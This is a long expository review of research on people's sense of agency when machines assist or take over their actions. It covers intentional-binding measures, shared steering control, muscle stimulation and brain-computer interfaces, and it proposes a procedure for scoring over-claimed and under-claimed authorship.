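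One problem with the clock is that people report a time by judging where its hand was. *A spatial-attentional mechanism underlies action-related distortions of time judgment* proposes that someone who has just acted attends to the hand sooner, and that this changes where they think it was when the tone sounded. If so, part of the shift in the tone's reported time comes from how people watch the clock.

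### Intentional binding with interval estimates

In the other version, people estimate the gap between an action and its effect without a clock, either in milliseconds or by holding down a key for as long as the gap seemed to last. Binding is the average estimate in a baseline condition, without a voluntary action, minus the average estimate after a voluntary action. According to Dewey and Knoblich, researchers using this method have reported binding at delays of up to 4 seconds. This makes the method more practical than the clock version for studying software that takes a moment to respond.

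Binding must be measured against a baseline. In *Sense of agency predicts severity of moral judgments* (2023), people underestimated the gap by 205 milliseconds after their own action and by 164 milliseconds in control trials, so the binding was 41 milliseconds.

Kong, Vernet and Farnè (2026), in *The sense of agency in near and far space*, complain that researchers often treat the raw error as binding. To compare two interfaces, A and B, a tester needs the difference between two differences:

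(baseline_A − active_A) − (baseline_B − active_B).

Unless estimates for passive presses are subtracted from those for active presses, anything about an interface that makes time seem shorter will look like a stronger feeling of agency. Kong and colleagues used this correction to re-examine an earlier claim that people feel more agency over a nearby light bulb than over one further away. The claim rested on estimates after active presses alone. Once they subtracted the estimates for passive presses, the advantage of the nearer bulb was about 11 milliseconds on a screen and about 1 millisecond on a real table.

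### Binding without intention

Haggard and colleagues took binding as a sign that the brain links intentional actions to their effects. A rival explanation is that people perceive any cause and its effect as closer together in time, whether the cause is intentional or not. This would be a serious problem for studies of shared control, because a machine's actions would then produce binding just as the user's do.

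Buehner (2012), in *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future*, asked people to predict when a light would flash. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Causation Warps Our Perception of Time*, some participants pressed a button that produced the flash, others watched a machine press the button, and in a baseline condition a signal light preceded the flash without causing it. People expected the flash earlier when a button press caused it, with no significant difference between their own presses and the machine's. This does not prove that the two effects were equal, but the machine's press clearly had an effect.

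Suzuki, Lush and colleagues (2019), in *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, studied binding in virtual reality, using a set-up described in the research team's blog post (NeuroBanter, *Intentional binding without intentional action*, 2019). In one condition, people pressed a virtual button and saw a virtual hand move with their own. In another, they kept still while the virtual hand pressed the button and a device on their finger delivered the touch. In a third, the button went down by itself. A tone followed each time, and people estimated the gap between the button press and the tone. The statistical evidence favoured equal binding whether people moved or only watched the hand, and both conditions produced more binding than the button that moved alone. In a follow-up, however, people reported a stronger sense of agency when they had pressed the button themselves, so their reports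 showed a difference that the binding measure had not.

Defenders of the measure reply that this result does not replicate. Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, ran three versions of the experiment with 26 people each. In the version closest to the original, people's estimates averaged 378 milliseconds when they pressed the button, 410 when they watched the hand and 411 when the button moved alone. People also gave shorter estimates for a real press than for a watched one in the other two versions (271 against 335, and 315 against 351). Wiesing and Zimmermann conclude that intention drives binding. Their comparison did not support their earlier suspicion that people in the original experiment had drifted towards middling estimates, which would have hidden the effect. They now suspect that the original hand-tracking equipment explains the earlier result.

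Their data support only the narrower claim that pressing a button adds to binding. People who press a button also move a muscle and feel their arm move, and people who watch a virtual hand do neither, so the difference need not come from intention. Kong and colleagues dealt with part of this problem in an earlier virtual-reality experiment, which they reanalysed in 2026. In one condition the experimenter pushed the participant's finger onto the button, and a cue made the moment of the press about equally predictable in every condition. They found evidence against voluntary presses producing more binding than pushed ones. Both kinds of press produced clear binding compared with watching a bulb light up without a press.

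Even the basic binding effect sometimes fails to appear. Mariano and colleagues (2026), in *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting*, had people switch on a virtual bulb with active or passive movements. In one of their two experiments, they found no binding at any delay, and at 400 and 600 milliseconds the passive movements compressed perceived time more than the active ones. They took this as a sign that participants had no implicit sense of agency. That follows only if binding is a valid measure of agency, and this result gives some reason to doubt that it is.

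The 2025 meta-analysis concluded that motor and non-motor processes both contribute to binding. This suggests a compromise in which causal beliefs, predictability and sensation may each produce some binding, and a voluntary movement may add more under some conditions. That would explain the conflicting experiments, but it would not make binding more useful to a tester, who can measure only the total and not what each process contributes.

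### Binding and what people say

If binding measures the same thing as ratings, people who show more binding should also give higher ratings. Dewey and Knoblich's 78 participants reproduced the gap between key press and tone by holding down the space bar. They showed clear binding overall, but its correlations with their ratings from the same task were only 0.17, 0.08 and 0.13 at the three delays, none significant. Random error in the binding scores does not fully explain these weak correlations, because people who showed strong binding at one delay tended to show it at the others (correlations of 0.41 to 0.72). *Influence of voluntary action and outcome valence on the sense of agency* (2023) also found that its two measures responded differently to outcomes, and it cites other studies that found no significant correlation.

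However, the study rules out only a strong link, not a modest one. With 78 people, a measured correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.05 to 0.38. Dewey and Knoblich add that the participants plainly caused the tones, which left little doubt for the ratings to measure, and that the clock version might have done better. The clock version would at least have been a different test. Wiesing and Zimmermann cite a 2022 study by Siebertz and Jansen in which binding scores from the clock and from interval estimates did not correlate.

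Experiments that vary the situation avoid the problem that people use rating scales differently. *Context-induced contrast and assimilation effects in explicit and implicit measures of agency* (Ma, Hommel and Chen, 2019) found in a pilot study that both ratings and binding rose when a virtual hand followed the participant's movements more consistently. This supports those who defend a link between the two measures. But when the researchers varied what people had experienced beforehand and removed the break before the test, the effect on ratings reversed while the effect on binding did not. *Exploring implicit and explicit aspects of sense of agency* (Moore, Middleton and colleagues, 2012) also found that the two measures diverged when actions caused outcomes only some of the time.

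Dewey and Knoblich describe a study by Obhi and Hall that is the most relevant case for work with machines. One person started a movement and a second was carried along with it. Both showed binding, but only the person who started the movement reported a sense of agency. A tester who relied on binding would have concluded that the second person felt agency too, although that person did not report it.

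The passenger may have had the feeling of agency without noticing it, since the feeling and the judgement of agency can differ. But if every disagreement between binding and reports can be explained this way, none could ever count against binding. *Comparing Metacognitive Representations of Bodily and External Agency* notes that binding is a proxy that does not address the subjective experience directly. Binding can reasonably supplement ratings when a tester compares groups under well-matched conditions, but testers should not use it to overrule what a person says or to decide whether one bookkeeper felt in control of one payment.

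### Current practice

For their systematic review *Whose mind is it anyway?*, Villa, Barth and colleagues (2025) looked for studies of agency in cognitive augmentation, meaning technology that improves memory, attention or decisions. None of the 434 publications they screened met their original criteria. They had 27 after widening the criteria to include related subjects such as muscle stimulation, virtual reality and AI applications. They observe that augmentation studies usually rely on intentional binding, or on questionnaires or interviews after the task, and so miss changes in agency while people work.

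Villa and colleagues' remedy is electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. They reanalysed recordings from 27 people who played two rounds of a card game. The researchers told the players before one round that an AI system was sharpening their perception with inaudible sounds, and before the other that it was switched off. No such system existed, so the players contributed equally in both rounds. Activity in two frequency bands was higher when players believed they were being helped, which Villa and colleagues interpret as a reduced sense of agency, although elsewhere in the paper they describe the activity as lower with help. More importantly, none of the questionnaire items they list measured how much control the players felt or how much of the result they claimed, so the experiment cannot distinguish a change in felt agency from a change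 in attention or expectation.

The questionnaire also shows that a scale can mislead when researchers mistake its midpoint. Players rated the statement that the system had improved their performance at 4.11 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7. Villa and colleagues tested this against 3 as the undecided answer and found a significant difference. The midpoint is 4, and the significant difference disappears when the ratings are tested against that value.

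*Human Autonomy and Sense of Agency in Human-Robot Interaction* (Glawe, Schmeckel and colleagues, 2026) reviews 22 studies published from 2011 to early 2024, selected from 728 records. Most concerned autonomy, the experience of acting willingly and in line with one's values. Seven measured the sense of agency. Five of these used binding, three with interval estimates and two with the clock, and only one of the five also asked for a rating. Of the three studies that collected agency ratings, two used a single item about control.

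Two of the binding studies used the estimated interval without subtracting a baseline. One found less agency when a robot looked away than when it made eye contact, and the other found more agency with a human or human-like partner than with a simple motor. By Kong and colleagues' argument, both results might just mean that a face or a gaze changes how long a moment seems. The measures that Glawe and colleagues list also do not compare people's sense of agency with what they actually contributed, so studies using them can show that people feel less agency beside a robot, but not whether those people are wrong.

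### A procedure

To measure how much authorship the bookkeeper claims, a tester first lists the decisions each payment required: whether to pay, which account, how much and when. The tester then checks the log to see who or what made each decision. For a random set of payments, the tester asks her right after the click, before the outcome is known, "Who or what decided the account?" She can answer "I did", "the agent did", "both" or "I don't know", and the tester varies the order of these options. If she answers "both", she rates each contribution from 0 to 100. For another random set, the tester asks only after the outcome is known. Comparing the two sets shows how much success and failure change her claims, without asking her the same question twice about the same payment.

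Some precautions keep the interviewer from suggesting the answer. The sample should include payments that the agent handled alone and payments that she prepared alone. The interviewer should not know what the log contains, and should ask for a free account ("How did this payment come about?") before using words such as "control" or "responsible". Her manager should not see the individual answers, because that would give her a reason to claim the good payments and disown the bad ones. After an accident, an investigator can no longer question her before the outcome, but should at least record her account before showing her the log.

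A source-memory test, given some days later, is worth adding for written work. A binding measure is worth adding only if the effect follows the action within a few seconds, the tester can set up a matched passive condition, and the question is about groups of users.

The score is the claimed share minus the actual share, for the same outcome and in the same units. A positive score means over-claiming and a negative score means under-claiming. Suppose ten payments have 40 features in total. According to the log, the bookkeeper settled 8 (20 per cent), but she claims 18 (45 per cent), so she over-claims by 25 percentage points. The tester should also count individual mistakes. If her 18 claims include 6 of the 8 features she actually settled, she wrongly claimed 12 and wrongly disowned 2, so she was mistaken about 14 of the 40.

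For a long run of decisions, it is easier to ask for a number that can be checked against the log, such as "Of the last 100 recommendations, how many did you overrule?" If she says 20 and the log shows 5, she over-claims by 15 percentage points. To compare her answer with the entropy share, the tester must first convert it to an entropy share too. Under the conditions of the earlier example, overriding 5 per cent of recommendations gives an entropy share of 0.29, and overriding 20 per cent gives 0.72. She therefore over-claims by 0.43, though her unconverted 20 per cent would look like under-claiming next to 0.29.

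If one person over-claims by 30 points and another under-claims by 30, their average error is zero, so the tester should also report the average size of the errors, ignoring their sign. When the log doesn't establish the exact share, the tester can use a range. For example, if the records are compatible with anything from 20 to 40 per cent, a bookkeeper who claims 35 has made no demonstrable error, while one who claims 70 has over-claimed by at least 30 points.

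## Movements assisted or taken over by a machine

A person and a machine may both be steering a movement at the same instant, with their commands combined into one action. Engineers call this shared control. It makes a movement harder to divide than a payment, for which an analyst can identify each decision and look up who made it.

### How shared control blends commands

The simplest way to combine two commands is a weighted average:

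output = a × human command + (1 − a) × machine command.

The human weight, a, runs from 0 (the machine alone) to 1 (the person alone). Suppose a driver turns the wheel 10 degrees to the left while a lane-keeping system steers 2 degrees to the right. If a is 0.3, the wheels turn 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−2) = 1.6 degrees to the left.

Subtracting the human command from both sides gives the departure from what the person asked for:

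output − human command = (1 − a) × (machine command − human command).

The departure is zero whenever the two commands agree, whatever the value of a. If a driver and the car's system both steer 4 degrees to the left, the driver gets 4 degrees whether a is 0.9 or 0.1. A machine that anticipates people well can therefore do most of the steering without their noticing. If the machine's command never changes, the person's entropy share is 1 even at a = 0.1, so the weight also differs from the person's share of the result.

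Kumar and Srinivasan (2014), in *Naturalizing Sense of Agency with a Hierarchical Event-Control Approach*, used this formula in a chasing game. Sixteen people watched eight numbered circles, called wolves, some of which chased another circle, the sheep. One wolf's direction was an average of the directions set by the player's joystick and by a chasing program, and the researchers varied *a* from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. After each chase, players said which wolf was theirs and rated how much they had affected its movement. Authorship scores rose with *a*, and they were higher when the player's wolf caught the sheep. In a second experiment, with 22 people and four wolves, the scores rose with *a* only when the player's wolf failed to catch the sheep.

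The scores combine how often players picked a wolf with how much influence they claimed over it, so part of the rise may only mean that players found their own wolf more easily. But Limerick, Coyle and Moore (2014), in *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, describe an earlier experiment by the same researchers with a similar pattern in intentional binding. When people missed a target, binding weakened as the joystick had less influence over the movement, but it did not change in the same way when they hit the target.

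### Assistance that lowers felt control

In *I did that! Measuring Users’ Experience of Agency in their own Actions* (Coyle, Moore and colleagues, 2012), 24 people moved a mouse cursor to either of two targets. Software either left the cursor alone or pulled it towards the nearer target with mild, medium or strong force. At the strongest setting, the cursor kept moving to the target even if the hand stopped. Hitting the target set off a beep 150, 400 or 700 milliseconds later, and people estimated the delay. Their estimates were about 17 milliseconds too short without help and 16 too short with mild help, but 10 too long with medium help and 5 too long with strong help.

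Coyle and colleagues conclude that a computer can help up to a point without reducing the sense of agency, but the evidence is thin. The drop between mild and medium help was only 26 milliseconds, and the overall difference between the four settings barely reached statistical significance. Coyle and colleagues collected no ratings of control. They also had no condition in which the cursor moved the same way without the person acting, so by Kong and colleagues' argument, the stronger pull may simply have made time seem longer.

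In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) divided the work between person and machine by steps instead of blending their commands. Thirteen people with no particular flying expertise monitored a simulated aircraft and had to change its heading when another aircraft blocked the route. At the lowest level of automation, they chose the new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to apply it. At each higher level, the system took over one more of these steps, in the same order. A message 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds after the button press showed whether the manoeuvre had worked.

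With each increase in automation, people gave lower ratings, on a scale from 0 to 3, of how strongly they had caused the manoeuvre. Their estimates of the delay also grew longer, though not significantly at 750 milliseconds. Within each person, the two measures correlated at −0.84 on average, which Berberian and colleagues take as support for binding as a measure of agency. But each person's correlation was calculated from only four levels of automation, and automation affected both measures, so a strong correlation was likely even if the measures had nothing else in common.

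The falling ratings may have been accurate, because people did less at each step. People who only pressed the button were in much the same position as the bookkeeper who clicks "Approve". A low rating from them is accurate if it refers to the aircraft's heading, but too low if it refers to whether the aircraft turned at all.

### Assistance that raises felt control

Wen, Yamashita and Asama found the opposite in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (2015). Seventeen students used the left and right arrow keys to steer a moving dot into a square. The dot responded after 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds. On half the trials, whenever the dot was heading roughly towards the square, the program discarded any command that would have turned it away. In effect, a was 0 for those commands and 1 for all the others.

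The program discarded 31.5 per cent of commands at the shortest delay, 43.5 per cent at the middle one and 50.4 per cent at the longest. Even so, at the two longer delays students felt more in control of the dot with this help than without it, and they were also faster. At the shortest delay, 100 milliseconds, the help did not make them faster and made no difference to their ratings of control. Only one student noticed that the dot often failed to respond while it was heading for the square.

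The students were right in one sense, since the dot went where they wanted more easily. But a student who changed their mind could not have steered away while the dot was still heading towards the square. The students claimed too much if they meant that their key presses determined the dot's path.

Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, varied the amount of help more finely. People used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a bar that moved unpredictably from side to side. The computer reduced the distance between the cursor and the centre by a set percentage. This is the blending formula with the centre of the bar as the machine's command, so 33 per cent automation means a = 0.67. In two further conditions the computer increased this distance by 33 or 66 per cent, which means a weight above 1. The cursor disappeared if people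 stopped moving it for more than a second, so they had to keep steering even at full automation.

Thirty people took part in each of two experiments. They rated their control and performance from 1 to 7, without knowing about the automation.

| Automation | Human weight (a) | Felt control, compared with no automation |
|---|---|---|
| −66% (hindrance) | 1.66 | lower |
| −33% (hindrance) | 1.33 | no significant difference |
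| 33% | 0.67 | higher |
| 66% | 0.34 | no significant difference |
| 80%, 85%, 90% | 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 | no significant difference |
| 95% | 0.05 | lower |
| 100% | 0 | lower |

At 90 per cent automation, the joystick had a tenth of its normal influence on the cursor, yet people did not rate their control significantly lower than with an unassisted joystick. Their steering seems to have become less careful. In the sample recordings from one participant, the joystick strayed further from the target as automation increased, while the cursor stayed close to it.

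Telling people about the help may not correct the error. Ueda and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Inoue, Takeda and Kimura in which assistance raised participants' sense of control even though they knew they were being helped.

### Machines that move the body

Electrical muscle stimulation contracts a muscle by sending a current through the skin, so a machine can move someone's finger before they move it themselves. In Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes's *Preemptive Action* (2019), twelve people tapped a target on a touchscreen as soon as it appeared. Unaided, they took 267 milliseconds on average. The researchers then stimulated the ring finger at random moments, from 200 milliseconds before the target appeared to 400 milliseconds after, and masked the tingling with vibrating motors. After each tap, participants rated their authorship of it from 1 ("I did not do it") to 7 ("I did it").

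Taps that the current triggered just as the target appeared scored 1.25 on average. Taps triggered about 300 milliseconds later scored 6.81, but by then people would usually have moved on their own, so the machine saved them no time. As a compromise, Kasahara and colleagues recommend triggering the tap about 160 milliseconds after the target appears. This made people about 80 milliseconds faster, and according to the paper, they still felt they had started the movement.

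That feeling is partly correct. The person meant to tap and would have tapped a moment later, so the machine changed only the timing. But the person is wrong about what moved the finger, and that mistake would matter if they had decided at the last moment not to tap. *Primed Action* (Tanaka, Mathews and Lopes, 2025) reports that careful timing preserves much less agency when the person and the device intend different things.

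Tanaka and colleagues tried a gentler method, a magnetic pulse that makes the motor cortex readier to act but is too weak to move the hand. Twelve people pressed a key in response to a signal in three conditions: with this pulse, with a sham pulse to another part of the brain, and with muscle stimulation timed to give a similar speed. They felt less agency with muscle stimulation than with either pulse. However, reaction times did not differ significantly between the conditions in the overall test, so the experiment is weak evidence that the magnetic pulse speeds people up without reducing their sense of agency.

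The ratings for muscle stimulation were also lower than in the 2019 experiment. Tanaka and colleagues think this is because their participants compared it with movements that were entirely their own, whereas the 2019 participants had also experienced stimulation that came much earlier. A rating of 4 out of 7 therefore means little unless the tester knows what else the person experienced.

In both experiments, people moved in response to a signal, so the researchers could predict what they intended. In *Sense of Agency in Closed-loop Muscle Stimulation*, Gehrke, Terfurth and Gramann (2024) instead let people tap whenever they felt the urge. When a program detected the slow change in brain activity that precedes a voluntary movement, it triggered the muscle with an electric current. The researchers analysed data from ten people, who each tapped unaided, then let the current move their finger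 without intending to move it, and finally worked with the system. A tone followed each tap, and people estimated the delay between the two.

People underestimated the delay by 161 milliseconds when they tapped unaided, 135 when the current moved them and 162 with the system, differences that could easily be due to chance. Their ratings of control did differ, and the rating for the system fell between the other two. The published gaps between the ratings (4.8, 3.1 and 2.9 points) are inconsistent with one another, but the order of the ratings is clear. The program sometimes failed to detect an intention, and people then tapped unaided. One rating covered both kinds of tap, so the middle rating does not show that people felt half in control of each tap.

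In interviews, some participants called the stimulation random or a coincidence. One thought it had overlapped with their own movement 40 per cent of the time, and two others said 15 per cent. If the program had read their intentions correctly, these participants were claiming too little authorship, since their own brain activity had triggered the current. But the researchers did not ask after each tap whether the stimulation had matched an intention, so they could not tell how many of these doubts were justified.

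### Why the results conflict

One explanation is that success raises felt control while visible departures from one's own command lower it. Ueda and colleagues' data allow a fairly direct test. For the same joystick error, 66 per cent help shifts the cursor as far towards the target as 66 per cent hindrance shifts it away. People felt more control with help than with hindrance, at both 66 and 33 per cent. The difference can therefore be explained by whether the shift served the person's goal, but not by its size.

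Felt control does not always follow performance. When automation rose from 66 to 100 per cent, people felt much less in control, although they thought they were performing at least as well. Wen and colleagues found a similar pattern with delays. Students who had help and a 400-millisecond delay felt less control than students who had no help and a 100-millisecond delay, although they performed about as well or better.

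But this explanation does not cover every case. When the current moved a finger just as the target appeared, the finger hit the right target faster than any unaided person could, and people still denied having done it. In the aircraft experiment, people whose system chose the heading had given no heading command that the aircraft could deviate from. Success seems to increase people's sense of control only when they are already giving a command that could plausibly have produced it. The students using the arrow keys and the people using the joystick were steering throughout.

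With that addition, the two sets of findings are compatible. Assistance lowers people's sense of control when it visibly replaces something they would have done, and raises it when it unobtrusively improves something they are still doing. Different measures may also explain some of the conflict, since Coyle and colleagues used only time estimates, while Wen and colleagues and Ueda and colleagues used only ratings.

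### Driving

Cars combine both kinds of assistance. Under the standard classification, a Level 1 system assists with either steering or speed, and a Level 2 system handles both while the driver keeps watch. At Level 3, the car drives itself but may prompt the driver to take over. In *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019) worry that drivers who no longer feel any agency will treat a Level 2 car as if it were Level 3. They describe a study in which reminders got drivers to hold the wheel and look at the road, but the drivers still failed to prevent a crash. An investigator therefore can't take hands on the wheel as proof that the driver was contributing.

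The joystick experiments suggest the opposite danger, that drivers feel in control when their steering has little effect. If a is 0.1 and the system steers correctly, only a tenth of each steering error affects the car's path. If the system then switches off, a jumps to 1 and the same careless steering has ten times the effect. The 90 per cent threshold was found with a cursor, however, and may not hold for a car. Ueda and colleagues expect it to vary between machines. They suggest that people steering a tanker might still feel in control at even higher levels of automation, because it responds so slowly that they cannot easily tell what their own steering has done.

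### Robot partners

The evidence from binding does not fit the simple idea that people might credit themselves with less when they regard a robot working beside them as an agent, and so as another possible author. In an experiment by Obhi and Hall that Limerick and colleagues describe, people pressed a key to produce a tone together with a hidden partner, either a human or a computer, and then learned who had caused it. They showed binding with a human partner whether or not they had caused the tone, but none with a computer, even when they knew they had caused it. If seeing the partner as an agent were enough to reduce binding, the human should have reduced it more than the computer.

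Obhi and Hall suggest that people unconsciously assume they have no control when they are paired with a computer. But intentional binding is a poor guide to what people would claim, and a hidden computer is not much like a robot with a face. To find out whether a robot's appearance matters, a tester should give the same machine a face and a name for only some users, then compare how much of the work each group claims.

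### Recognising each error

To find these errors, a tester should record the person's raw command, the machine's command and the output at every moment. The test must include moments when the two commands differ, because when they match, the output is the same no matter how much weight the person's command gets. In a simulator, the tester can create such moments by asking the person to steer somewhere the system does not expect.

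The clearest sign of over-claiming is that users' raw input gets worse while their ratings of control stay the same or rise. Users may also fail to notice discarded commands, which the tester can check by asking how many of their last 100 key presses had no effect. Users who over-claim may also expect to do nearly as well without the machine, so the tester can ask them to predict their unassisted score and then switch the help off.

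Feedback unrelated to the result can also inflate people's claims of control. In *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, Nakashima and Kumada (2022) asked people to press a key to stop a moving circle, and told them in advance that on some trials it would stop regardless of what they did. On those trials, people felt more control if the circle flashed when they pressed the key. If ratings of control fall when a tester removes such a flash or click and changes nothing else, the feedback was inflating them.

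Under-claiming is likely when ratings fall after a delay even though the machine carried out every command, or when people credit the machine with a movement that their own commands would have produced anyway. The tester can check the second case by replaying the recorded commands in the simulator with *a* set to 1 and seeing whether the result is the same. The replay is reliable only for short stretches, because a person who had seen the cursor or the car drift would have steered differently.

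## False claims of control with scalp-recorded brain-computer interfaces

People who use a brain-computer interface can easily mistake a movement that the machine produced for one of their own. They keep still, so they don't feel their hand move as they would when steering a cursor with a joystick, and they can often tell only from the screen whether the system has detected what they were trying to do.

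### From imagined movement to moving cursor

Most of these interfaces use EEG to detect imagined movement. At rest, the brain's motor areas produce rhythmic activity of roughly 8 to 30 cycles a second. When a person moves a hand or imagines moving it, this rhythm weakens, mainly on the opposite side of the head.

In *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015) used this rhythm to move a cursor. Volunteers wore 27 electrodes and imagined clasping their left or right hand, whichever an arrow indicated. Software used about 40 or 50 of these trials to weight the electrodes so that the signals for the two kinds of imagery differed as much as possible. It then fitted a decoder, a formula that combines the weighted strengths of the rhythm into a score, positive for one hand and negative for the other. When the volunteers used the interface,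 the software averaged the last second of the recording and moved the cursor left or right depending on whether the score was positive or negative. The further the score was from zero, the faster the cursor moved.

A simplified decoder might use only the strength of the rhythm over the left motor area (L) and the right motor area (R), and move the cursor right when the score ln(R/L) is positive and left when it is negative. Suppose L and R both start at 8. If a person imagines moving the right hand and L falls to 4, the score is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, and the cursor moves right. If stray activity then lowers R to 3, the score becomes ln 0.75 ≈ −0.29, and the cursor moves left, although the person is still imagining the same movement.

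The person feels neither change. Their hand has not moved, so it sends back no sensations of position or touch to compare with the screen. If the cursor goes the wrong way, they cannot tell directly whether they lost concentration, they imagined the movement badly, or the decoder made a mistake. Timing does not help much either. *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* (2025) points out that users have to keep up the effort for several seconds before the device responds, so even those with genuine control cannot predict exactly when it will move.

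In *Synchronous motor imagery and visual feedback of finger movement* (2023), people felt some agency over a rubber hand when its finger moved in time with a movement they were imagining. This suggests that imagining a movement, as making one does, produces a prediction of how it will feel. The brain could compare that prediction with what appears on the screen, as the comparator model would require to explain agency without movement.

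### A cursor that moved at random

After training, Evans and colleagues asked fifteen people to move the cursor to the side an arrow indicated. After each attempt, participants answered yes or no when asked whether they had felt in control of the cursor.

In the first study, with eight people, the researchers delayed the cursor's response by up to 3.75 seconds. Participants said yes on 84 per cent of trials without a delay and on 58 per cent at the longest delay. On half the trials, the researchers also reversed the cursor, so it moved right when participants imagined moving their left hand. On those trials, they said yes only 20 to 34 per cent of the time, and the delay made no significant difference. In the second study, with seven people, delays of up to a second had no detectable effect, although delays of 150 to 300 milliseconds can weaken the sense of agency over ordinary movements.

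Both studies included trials on which the cursor moved at random, regardless of the person's brain activity. Participants claimed control on 39 per cent of these trials on average. Individuals differed widely, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points.

The claims of control over the random cursor were plainly false. The reversed trials are harder to score, because the participants' brain signals still determined the cursor's path. If they had imagined the other hand, the cursor would have tended to go the other way. Participants who denied control were right if they meant that the cursor was not doing what they wanted, but wrong if they meant that it was not responding to them. They could not easily test whether it was responding, because they had been told to keep imagining the same hand whatever the cursor did. Participants also denied control on 42 per cent of the trials with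 the longest delay and no reversal, although the cursor was following their brain signals a few seconds late.

The cursor's movement on the screen largely explained people's answers. They said yes more often when the cursor spent more of the time moving towards the side that the arrow had indicated. The point at which they were equally likely to say yes or no ranged from 62 to 68 per cent of the time, depending on the condition. Evans and colleagues then tested whether decoding accuracy, the share of the time that the brain signals matched the correct hand, explained any of the remaining variance in the answers, and found that it explained 0.07 per cent.

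This result is good evidence that people could not sense how accurately the decoder was working, but it does not rule out some influence from their own effort. The decoder can misclassify the brain signals of a person who is imagining the right movement, so its accuracy is a poor measure of what the person was trying to do. In addition, only the altered and random trials could separate the effect of the cursor's direction from that of the decoder's output, because the two were identical when the cursor was neither delayed nor reversed.

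The arrow also limits the conclusions, because the researchers chose each direction. People may have said yes when the cursor followed the arrow because the task had gone well. Schreiner and colleagues could not rule out the same tendency to take credit for success. The participants were also a small, selected group. They typically had about 80 practice trials with the cursor, and the researchers dismissed anyone who still could not control it after up to five blocks of 40.

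Fard and Grosse-Wentrup (2014) found a similar threshold in *The Influence of Decoding Accuracy on Perceived Control*, where they varied the accuracy of a simulated interface with two possible commands. Users felt in control more often than not once accuracy reached 65 per cent, and accuracy above 75 per cent added little to that feeling. Finishing the task in time also made them more likely to feel in control. Users may therefore say they are in control of a system that gets more than a third of their commands wrong, when guessing would get half of them wrong.

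### Hands that nobody was controlling

The cursor experiment mixed random trials with trials on which people had real control, so participants had good reason to believe that the interface worked. In *Tracking the Sense of Agency in BCI Applications*, van Acken (2012) gave people no control at all. Six students wore an EEG cap in front of a virtual hand on a screen. They believed that the hand would give a thumbs-up if they imagined moving their left hand, and make an "okay" sign if they imagined moving their right. A voice named the gesture, and 2.5 or 5.5 seconds later a short film showed the virtual hand moving. On 6 of the 60 trials in each session, van Acken showed the wrong gesture to imitate a real interface's mistakes.

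The students answered the same two questions about control and will as the participants in Wegner's mirror experiments. Their ratings averaged 5.0 out of 7 at the shorter delay and 4.33 at the longer one. Four of the six said afterwards that they had believed they were controlling the hand. Another had slight doubts because they had noticed that the hand performed no worse when they were nearly dozing off. The sixth claimed to have seen through the trick halfway through the first session, but had rated their control during that session at 5.

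Some students also blamed themselves for the wrong gestures. One thought they must have made mistakes, even though they had been thinking about their left hand when the virtual hand made the "okay" sign. People can therefore wrongly take responsibility for failures as well as successes.

The set-up fits Wegner's three conditions well, because the students thought of a movement, saw roughly what they expected and had no other person to credit. That may be why their ratings were higher than the 3.00 in the first mirror experiment, where a helper stood behind the participant. But six students are too few for a reliable comparison, and van Acken withdrew his significance tests in a revised version because the data did not meet their assumptions. He also had no comparison group with genuine control and none that knew the control was fake, so it is unclear how much of a rating of 5 came from an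 illusion and how much from going along with the experimenter's claim.

A larger body of work also finds that people claim control they don't have. In *Ownership and Agency of an Independent Supernumerary Hand* (2016), an extra virtual hand moved on 80 per cent of the trials on which people imagined a movement. Most of them believed they were controlling it, although the interface was fake. The 2025 study of sensorimotor oscillations used a sham interface for its main experiment because it reliably produced the illusion of control, regardless of how well each participant could use a real one.

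### Adding successes to genuine control

A designer can also mix false successes with real ones. Hougaard, Knoche and colleagues (2022) tested this technique, which they call fabricated input, in *Modulating Frustration and Agency Using Fabricated Input for Motor Imagery BCIs*.

Thirteen stroke patients played two games, one in which a kiwi bird had to jump over obstacles and one in which they squeezed a virtual stress ball. They wore an EEG headband and believed they were using a brain-computer interface that responded to a particular way of blinking. An eye-tracker actually detected their blinks, which gave the researchers an almost complete record of the patients' attempts that EEG could not have provided.

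Each round had 20 trials, and the software drew each trial's outcome at random from a set of 20. If it drew "accept", the patient's blink made the bird jump. If it drew "reject", blinking had no effect and the bird walked into the obstacle. If it drew "fabricate", the bird jumped at a random moment in the five-second window for blinking. Ten of the 20 outcomes were always "accept", so patients had genuine control in half the trials. The researchers made 0, 3, 6 or 10 of the others "fabricate" and the rest "reject". If a patient did not blink when the software had drawn "accept" or "reject", the trial counted as a rejection and the software saved the drawn outcome.

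After each round, patients rated how strongly they agreed that they had controlled when the bird jumped or the ball squeezed. They also rated their frustration. The averages below are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Fabricated successes | Total successes | Felt control: bird | Felt control: ball | Frustration: bird | Frustration: ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
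| 15% | 65% | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| 30% | 80% | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 100% | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

Although these ratings are not percentages of the jumps that patients claimed, the rise from 0.54 to 0.87 is informative because the patients were contributing no more than before. Their mistake was reasonable, since they had blinked, the bird had jumped, and nothing on the screen showed whether they had caused the jump or it would have happened anyway.

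However, the ratings were unreliable. Each patient's ratings agreed poorly between the two games. In one round of the ball game, a patient sat outside the eye-tracker's range throughout, so every success he saw was fabricated. He gave this round the highest possible rating for control, as he did every other round, yet complained that the game was cheating. Another patient was not frustrated when the bird failed to jump, because he thought it could decide for itself whether to listen.

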